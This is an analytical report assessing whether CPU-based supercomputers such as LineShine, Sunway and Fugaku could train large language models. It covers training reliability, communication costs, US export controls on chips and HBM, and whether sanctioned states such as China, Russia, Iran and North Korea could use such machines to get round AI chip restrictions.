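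A single data centre of AI accelerators can have several times LineShine's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, while LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000. According to Epoch AI, Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### Checking an estimate for the whole of Fugaku

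The Next Platform suggested that all of Fugaku could train a 150-billion-parameter model on 4.37 trillion tokens. This would require 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than training DeepSeek-V3 did, and would take 186 days at 25% of Fugaku's FP32 peak.

That is 11.5 times as long as Fugaku-LLM would have taken at the same efficiency, because the article scaled up both the parameters and the tokens to match the extra nodes. In the time the original run took, the whole machine could manage any one of these:

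- 150 billion parameters on 380 billion tokens
- 13 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens
- 44 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens

The first would be a poor use of the machine because it would have only 2.5 training tokens per parameter. Fugaku-LLM had 29, and Trinity Large had about 1,300 per active parameter.

Even with a bigger share of the machine, training the larger model would turn a 16-day job into a six-month one. The Next Platform gives no training time, so its suggestion is not impossible, but a reader would naturally assume a similar schedule. It also questioned whether anyone could find that many tokens.

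### Would a language model run at the measured speeds?

LineShine reached its speed with very large batches, and Sunway probably did too. Older language models used 4 to 20 million tokens per step, too few to keep most of either machine busy. Newer models have used much larger batches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grew to 94.4 million tokens, and Sirovatka and colleagues raised Trinity Large's to 134 million. LineShine's satellite run used 252 million.

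With a batch of 94.4 million tokens, each of LineShine's 20,480 nodes would get about 4,600 tokens per step, compared with 12,300 in the satellite run. But each token would need nearly eight times as much arithmetic, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and the satellite model has 6.3 billion. Each node would therefore do almost three times as much arithmetic per step. On Sunway, each node would get about 980 tokens, enough to ease the memory limit that a batch of 4 million tokens would hit.

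So batch size probably doesn't rule out using a whole machine for a model like this. Training would still be slower early on, because DeepSeek started with small batches and increased them over time.

The number of experts is a bigger concern. At 16 bytes per parameter, the full training state of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up to 26 TB, which would fill the memory of about 45 LineShine nodes. Each token goes to 6 of 384 experts in each of 61 layers, and most of those experts would be on other nodes. DeepSeek also dropped an earlier limit on how many nodes a token's experts could span, which makes it harder to keep traffic local.

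A rough calculation shows how much this matters on LineShine:

1. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB in a 16-bit format. Sending it to six experts and bringing six results back moves 172 KB.
2. The backward pass doubles this, and 61 layers bring the total to about 21 MB per token.
3. With 4,600 tokens per step, each node sends about 97 GB.
4. At the node's full 200 GB/s, this takes half a second. If bandwidth narrows by a factor of 7.67 between distant nodes, as Lockwood infers, it takes 3.7 seconds.

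A step would take 18 seconds at LineShine's measured speed, so the exchange could add about a fifth to the step time if the software did not overlap it with computation. The delay could be longer, because all-to-all exchanges seldom reach full bandwidth. It looks manageable, but no one has published a test of it on LineShine.

### Keeping a run going for months

In most large training jobs, one failed node stops all the others, because they are waiting for its results. Engineers therefore save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, at regular intervals. After a failure they replace the node, reload the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work.

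The published accounts of the CPU training runs give no failure rates. But the effect of node count is easy to calculate, since a machine with N nodes fails N times as often as a single node:

| Average time between failures of one node | LineShine (20,480 nodes) | Sunway (96,000 nodes) | Fugaku (158,976 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.3 hours | 55 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 50 years | 21 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.8 hours |

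Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so that a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. Restarting might take another 24 minutes, the start-up time of the chemistry model on LineShine. Each failure then wastes 39 minutes. With the more reliable nodes, LineShine would lose about 3% of its time, Sunway 14% and Fugaku 24%. With the less reliable ones, LineShine would lose 15%, Sunway would lose most of its time, and Fugaku would make almost no progress. Spare nodes, quicker restarts and more frequent checkpoints would all reduce these losses.

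The machines' track record is short compared with the time a training run would need. LineShine's Linpack run lasted four and a half hours, and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 390 times as long. The drug-discovery project ran for 22.6 hours, but it was a less demanding test of reliability because a search through separate compounds can usually continue when one node fails.

Training can also go wrong when all the hardware works. DeepSeek's engineers encountered repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Returning to an earlier checkpoint got them past a spike but did not prevent the next one. They eventually found two remedies, which were to cap extreme values inside the experts and to choose each token's experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. The second remedy added about 20% to the running time, so the software switched it on only after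 a spike. Kimi K2's developers used a different optimizer and report no spikes.

On an unfamiliar machine, engineers would first have to work out whether a spike came from the model or from an error in their own routines. DeepSeek wrote routines that give the same result, to the last bit, every time they run, which makes such errors easier to trace. A team on Sunway or LineShine would probably have to write its own versions. Zhang and colleagues timed 20 steps, while a full run takes at least 350,000.

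### Sharing the machine with other science

A 73-day training run on 20,480 nodes would use 90% of LineShine. It would displace scientific work, so a language-model team would more likely get only a share of that computing time.

Fugaku-LLM used 8.7% of Fugaku's nodes. The same share of LineShine, running all year at the same efficiency, would provide about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to train one model the size of DeepSeek-V3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 2.3 years. An advantage of smaller allocations is that a job on 2,000 nodes fails about a tenth as often as one on 20,000.

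### Compute beyond the final run

These times cover only the final pretraining run. Epoch AI found that final runs account for less than half of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that also holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, developing a similar model from scratch would take LineShine more than 146 days, twice the time of the final run.

Much of the rest goes to experiments, in which developers test data mixtures, model designs and training settings at a smaller scale, because a mistake in the final run could waste months. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic calls such tests essential before committing to a long pretraining run. The article adds that Grok 4, despite its record amount of pretraining data, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers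 blame a lack of algorithmic improvements.

The final training run can shrink while the total compute used for development grows. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development probably took more once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A team with a CPU-based supercomputer could save much of this by copying published methods. DeepSeek and others describe their model designs and settings in detail, and Epoch AI notes that companies with little compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently. But settings tuned for GPUs may not suit a machine with different memory and networks, so the team would need to repeat some experiments.

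Reinforcement learning adds another stage. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained one model to imitate them. The specialists learned by generating many answers and having them scored. Generating answers demands much more of a processor's memory than pretraining does. Even at 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters alone take up about 800 GB, which would fill the HBM of 25 LX2 processors.

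CPUs may have an advantage in other parts of this stage. An agent that learns to code has to run the programs it writes, and CPUs are good at that. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for scientific AI that combines training with simulation, data retrieval and software tools. On LineShine, the same nodes could run the programs and train the model, but nobody has published a measurement of the time this would save.

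Serving the finished model to users takes additional computing power, and the nodes that serve it can't train the next model while they do so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving combined.

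## Do CPU-based supercomputers give sanctioned states a realistic way round chip controls?

China can build CPU-based supercomputers without American processors, which has largely let it get round US controls for scientific simulation. These machines are much less useful for getting round controls on AI chips. The US also restricts the tools, factories and memory needed to make advanced processors, whether CPUs or AI accelerators. Russia, Iran and North Korea are worse placed because none of them can make a processor like LineShine's LX2.

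### What the US controls cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them American goods, or foreign goods that fall under US rules, needs a licence. The Bureau has added Chinese supercomputing organisations in three main rounds:

- **2015.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) covers the National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and boards in its Tianhe machines, which US officials believed China was using in work on nuclear explosives. The Bureau would consider each licence application case by case.
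- **2019.** The Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. It described Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the defence university as the leaders of China's exascale programme. The Bureau would now normally refuse licences for the new entries.
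- **2021.** The Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added four more supercomputing centres, including Shenzhen's, and three chip designers, including Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium. The stated reason was their support for China's military, and the Bureau would again normally refuse licences.

The 2021 entry for the Shenzhen centre lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as an alias. TOP500 names an organisation of that name as LineShine's builder, so the US had restricted the builder's supplies five years before the machine topped the ranking.

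The listings seem to have pushed China towards its own chips without stopping its supercomputers. Tianhe-2 used Intel processors. Morgan describes its successor, Tianhe-3, as a combination of Phytium CPUs and a Chinese coprocessor, and estimates that it reached about 1.57 exaflop/s on Linpack. He says that China passed an exaflop/s before the US did, on two machines. Both machines used older manufacturing processes, took up a lot of space and were presumably expensive.

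In October 2022 the US extended its export controls beyond named organisations. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and introduced a control on supercomputers. Under the Bureau's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, exporters need a licence for even ordinary items if they know the items are going into a restricted supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within a space of about 1,180 cubic metres. By Dongarra's figure of 30.87 petaflop/s per cabinet, four of LineShine's roughly 90 cabinets would qualify.

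Other controls restrict manufacturing:

- **Foundries.** A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Since 2022, foreign foundries that use American technology have needed a licence to make chips for 28 listed Chinese organisations, including the Shenzhen centre.
- **Chipmaking tools.** The 2022 rule also restricted manufacturing equipment, and the Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised those restrictions a year later.
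- **HBM.** The US announced controls on HBM in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had by then stockpiled about 13 million stacks.

In January 2026 the US loosened its controls and began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. In November it tightened them by restricting the GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad. The limits on advanced chipmaking tools and HBM, which matter most for a home-designed CPU, continued to constrain Chinese production in 2026.

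### A home-designed chip still needs a factory

Limits on sales do little to a state that designs its own processor, because it no longer needs to buy one. The US limit on AI chips shows where the remaining problem lies. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the 2022 rule, and the main measure is now total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

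A chip has a different score for each number format, and the highest one counts. The LX2 does 960 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

960 × 8 = 7,680

The main threshold is 4,800, so the LX2 is 60% above it. The rule also covers some slower chips that have high performance for their area. The table compares the three CPUs with Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 950, a Chinese AI accelerator.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP |
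|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX (Fugaku) | 12.3 | 16 | 197 |
| SW26010-Pro (Sunway) | 55.3 | 16 | 885 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 960 | 8 | 7,680 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

China can use its own LX2s without American permission, whatever their score. But the score would matter if the designers wanted the chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry with the most advanced factories. TSMC would need a licence, and is unlikely to get one because the Shenzhen centre is on the Entity List.

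TPP also overstates the LX2's usefulness for AI training. The LX2 scores close to the Ascend 950 because it is very fast with 8-bit integers, which are awkward to train with. In 16-bit arithmetic it scores only 3,840, and the Ascend is probably about twice as fast.

Without TSMC, Chinese designers mostly depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin GPUs fits about 224 million. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

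SMIC works around this by printing a single layer of a chip in several passes. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that took apart a product made on SMIC's N+3 process, found that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's older N6, but that achieving this makes the process more complex, less efficient and harder to control. The extra steps raise the cost and the chance of a defect for both CPUs and accelerators.

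### Who designed and made the LX2?

LineShine's builders have not publicly identified the LX2's designer or manufacturer. Dongarra's report does not name either or specify the manufacturing process, and ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* says the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center has not disclosed who developed the chip.

Outside accounts mostly link the processor to Huawei. Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, calls it "Huawei's LX2" but gives no source. Morgan says the Shenzhen centre designed it with Huawei, presumably its chip division, HiSilicon.

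The software fits this account. The particle-physics simulations in *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* used Huawei's BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI communication library on LineShine. The chemistry model in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* used Huawei's KML mathematics library. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, since Huawei makes these tools for Arm servers and another company's Arm chip could use them too.

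Huawei was also working on a similar product, an unannounced Arm server processor with HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei preps new Kunpeng CPU with HBM*. That combination is rare, so Huawei seems the most likely designer or co-designer, but neither Huawei nor the Shenzhen centre has confirmed this.

SMIC is the most likely manufacturer, mainly because there are few alternatives. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, infers by elimination that SMIC used a 7-nanometre-class process. This reasoning is plausible but doesn't fully rule out TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, despite the controls.

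The origin of the HBM is also unconfirmed. Matsuoka describes it as domestic, and the unusual stack size gives that claim some support. Each LX2 has eight 4 GB stacks, whereas Epoch AI describes the foreign stockpile as mostly 16 GB stacks from Samsung, so the LX2's memory probably came from somewhere else.

LineShine was built when CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing very little HBM, according to Epoch AI. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* describes a 256-node pilot system already running LX2s in August 2025, and the full machine was in place by the end of that year. However, LineShine needs only about 1.45 million GB of HBM, the amount in about 15,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each, and a small production line might have supplied that.

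### The case for building CPUs anyway

LineShine's owners present self-sufficiency as its main advantage. According to Ling's *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* (2026), Huang Xiaohui, the Shenzhen centre's deputy director, said LineShine had achieved full independence in everything from hardware to core software. Peddie quotes another Shenzhen official, Li Xiaoli, on the machine's "complete self-reliance and controllability across the entire stack".

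A second argument is that one machine can serve both science and AI. Huang made this point too, and the centre lists large-scale AI training among LineShine's purposes. A government that needs a supercomputer for weather forecasts and aircraft design gets some AI capacity without building a separate cluster.

CPUs also don't need CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Most AI software works best with CUDA, and Huawei's Ascend accelerators need a less mature alternative called CANN. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. An Arm CPU can at least use ordinary compilers and the CPU version of PyTorch.

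These arguments are reasonable, but each has limits. China's factories still rely on imported lithography machines, and the LX2's instruction set comes from Arm, a British company. LineShine's users avoided CUDA but had to write their own fast routines. Huawei's software problem may also shrink, because the Ascend 950 has hardware support for CUDA's programming style.

Peddie concludes that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions". This is hard to dispute for the simulation work that such machines traditionally do, but the controls might still have delayed the machine or made it larger or more expensive. Its success with simulation is also not evidence that China can get round the limits on AI chips in the same way.

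### Could the same materials make AI accelerators?

Every LX2 uses advanced wafers and HBM that could have gone into an accelerator. How much accelerator production China gives up for each LX2 depends on whether wafers or HBM are scarcer.

The table compares the LX2 with two Huawei accelerators and the H100. The HBM capacities and silicon areas for Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI. The 910C's speed is inferred from Epoch AI's production totals. The 950DT's speed assumes that the chip is half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, which is the usual ratio.

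| Chip | 16-bit peak (teraflop/s) | HBM (GB) | Teraflop/s per GB of HBM | Teraflop/s per HBM stack | Processor silicon (mm²) | Teraflop/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 | 240 | 32 | 7.5 | 30 | Perhaps 450–900 | 0.27–0.53 |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | 128 | 6.1 | 98 | 1,330 | 0.59 |
| Ascend 950DT | 500 | 96 | 5.2 | 125 | 800 | 0.63 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 12.4 | 198 | 814 | 1.2 |

The LX2's silicon area is a rough estimate, because no official figure is available:

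1. Fugaku's A64FX has 8.8 billion transistors and 52 cores, including four that do not compute. That is about 169 million per core, counting its share of the caches and connections.
2. At the same rate, the LX2's 304 cores would need about 51 billion transistors.
3. At N+3's full density, they would take up about 450 mm². Real chips usually fall well short of a process's full density, and half that density would give 900 mm².

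The LX2 has slightly more peak speed per gigabyte of HBM than either Huawei chip, because it keeps most of its data in ordinary DDR memory. It has much less peak speed per stack, because its stacks are small. Gigabytes are probably the better measure of how much memory silicon a chip uses, and stacks the better measure of how much assembly work it needs.

The comparison is less favourable to LineShine in actual training. Its satellite run used 15.7% of the LX2's peak, while Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. If 950DTs also reached 30%, the number that could be made with LineShine's HBM would together train about a third faster than LineShine.

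The accelerator has a clearer advantage in how much training it gets from each wafer. An Ascend 950 has about 1.2 to 2.3 times the LX2's peak speed per square millimetre. After allowing for utilisation, it would do 2.2 to 4.5 times as much training with the same area of silicon. The ratio could be higher or lower in practice, because the number of working chips from a wafer also depends on die size and the defect rate.

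A single LineShine hardly affects China's supply of accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with a combined peak speed equal to that of 880,000 H100s. LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000 H100s. On the estimate above, LineShine's processors use 2% to 5% as much silicon as Huawei's 950-series output for the year.

Training a frontier model such as Grok 4 in 100 days would take 38 LineShines at the measured speed, or about 1.6 million LX2 CPUs. That is slightly more than the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The LX2s would also need more than twice the HBM that Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to supply to Huawei that year. The Ascends could in theory do the same computation in about 22 days at 30% utilisation, but they will go to many different customers, and half are designed for running models rather than training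 them.

### CPUs that avoid the scarce parts

A better argument for CPUs is that some of them need neither HBM nor an advanced factory. Sunway's SW26010-Pro uses ordinary DDR4 memory, and Morgan describes its manufacturing process in an earlier article as old 14-nanometre technology. A state could make such chips without diverting HBM or advanced factory capacity from its accelerator programme.

But a sanctioned state would need a very large number of CPUs. In the BaGuaLu run, each Sunway chip sustained 10.4 teraflop/s. An Ascend 950 at 30% utilisation would sustain about 150 teraflop/s, as much as 14 Sunway chips. Each of those 14 also needs its own memory, network connection and power supply.

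Accelerators can also do without HBM. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR, the version for processing users' prompts, probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 in 2026. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, over five times the Sunway chip's bandwidth. If HBM is the bottleneck, an accelerator with cheaper memory seems a better option than a CPU.

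### What China is building instead

China is putting far more of its advanced chipmaking into accelerators than into machines like LineShine. Huawei makes up for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's standard racks. According to Epoch AI, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will link up to 8,192 chips.

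At 500 teraflop/s per chip, one full SuperPoD would have a 16-bit peak of 4.1 exaflop/s, so three would exceed LineShine's 10.9 exaflop/s. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips in such a large system a full-speed connection, so performance will depend on software that keeps most communication between nearby chips, as it did for BaGuaLu on Sunway.

Sugon, which the US listed in 2019, has built a more direct rival to LineShine. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes the Sugon 8000, a machine for more than 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards. It is designed for high-precision simulation and for training and running large models. Developers have tuned over 300 applications for it, and more than 20 have run on the full system.

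Wang and Ma do not give the speed of the cards. If they match the accelerators in CNIS, the Chinese machine that trained the same chemistry model as LineShine, 100,000 of them would have a 16-bit peak of 47 exaflop/s, more than four times LineShine's. Each CNIS accelerator has more than half the FP64 speed of an LX2, so such a machine would also be faster for simulation, at least on paper.

The Sugon 8000 weakens the argument that a sanctioned state needs CPUs to run scientific computing and AI on one domestic machine. However, the account of the system comes from Chinese state media and does not mention any language model trained on it.

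Even with all this investment, China remains far behind in total output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay at around 1% until 2028. Smuggling ten times the domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise it to about 11%. Making more CPUs would not ease the HBM shortage, because the most capable CPUs also need HBM.

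### What do Chinese AI companies train on?

Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI, although they are using more domestic chips. They use some Nvidia GPUs in China and rent others in foreign data centres. Renting let them use chips they could not import.

The US has now restricted that option. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

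Moonshot's estimate suggests that domestic machines cannot easily replace rented GPUs. If LineShine or Sunway could replace them, losing access to foreign data centres should matter much less. No leading Chinese AI company is publicly known to have trained a major language model on either machine.

The new rule could still make CPU-based machines more attractive, because companies short of computing power may accept less convenient hardware. They would probably choose Huawei's Ascend chips first. Epoch AI expects pressure from the controls to improve Huawei's software, as Chinese developers find and report its weaknesses. LineShine has fewer AI users, so its software is likely to improve more slowly.

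### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Other sanctioned states lack the factories that make China's approach possible. Russia has experienced chip designers, but it relied on TSMC to make its best processors until 2022, when TSMC stopped. Russia's own factories work at around 65 to 90 nanometres, a level that leading chipmakers reached about 20 years ago.

Even if TSMC had manufactured them, Russian CPUs would have been poorly suited to training. The Elbrus-16C, designed for a 16-nanometre process, has an FP32 peak of about 1.5 teraflop/s. At 25% utilisation, it would take nearly 27,000 of them to sustain 10 petaflop/s, the speed needed to train Fugaku-LLM in 34 days.

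A state without a foundry could import ordinary server CPUs, which are easier to obtain than AI chips because so many companies use them. Recent Intel Xeons have matrix engines, and a 56-core model from 2023 peaks at roughly 100 teraflop/s in BF16. A thousand of them at 10% utilisation would sustain 10 petaflop/s, though their slower memory could make even 10% hard to reach.

A sanctioned state could train a model the size of Fugaku-LLM on a thousand smuggled server CPUs, but 25 H100s at 40% utilisation would do the same job and fit in four servers. A smuggler who can get that many CPUs across a border can probably get four GPU servers across as well.

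Russia seems to have relied on GPUs. Its fastest publicly listed supercomputer, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which Yandex acquired before the 2022 sanctions. At 40% utilisation, it could do the arithmetic used to train Fugaku-LLM in under two days. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian company had shipped about 1,100 Dell AI servers to Russia within a few months, some of them with H100s. If each server had eight GPUs, the total would be almost 9,000 GPUs, close to the 11,000 H100s needed to match LineShine's peak.

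Iran has much less publicly known computing power. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, had a reported speed of 0.56 petaflop/s when the government unveiled it in 2021. Training Fugaku-LLM at that speed would take about 20 months, even with perfect efficiency. North Korea has no publicly known supercomputer of significant size, and outsiders know little about what its researchers use.

Sanctioned states might also buy machines or computing time from China. That could help them more than designing their own CPUs, but they would have to compete with Chinese companies for hardware that is already scarce.

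### Models below the frontier

A sanctioned state does not need a frontier model for many of the tasks it may want to do, such as translating documents, transcribing intercepted calls, searching satellite images or running a chatbot whose training data it controls. Models with a few billion parameters can do much of this work, and CPU-based machines are fast enough to train them. At its measured speed, LineShine could do the arithmetic for training Fugaku-LLM in under six hours, although training a model of that size might not use the whole machine efficiently.

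States can also avoid most of the training by starting from an open-weight model. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens of specialised text takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.3% of the compute used to train Fugaku-LLM. A thousand imported Xeons could do this in a little over two hours at a combined 10 petaflop/s. Simorgh would take about six days at 25% of its reported speed. Controls on advanced chips can therefore do little to stop a state adapting a small model, whether or not it has a supercomputer.

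CPU-based machines may matter most to sanctioned states for work other than language models. The US first listed Chinese supercomputing centres because of suspected work on nuclear explosives, and the American machine El Capitan helps maintain the US nuclear stockpile, as Popa notes in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (2026). An LX2 is nearly as fast as an H100 at the FP64 arithmetic used in nuclear weapons simulations. No weapons work on LineShine is publicly known, but China no longer has to buy American processors for this kind of computing.
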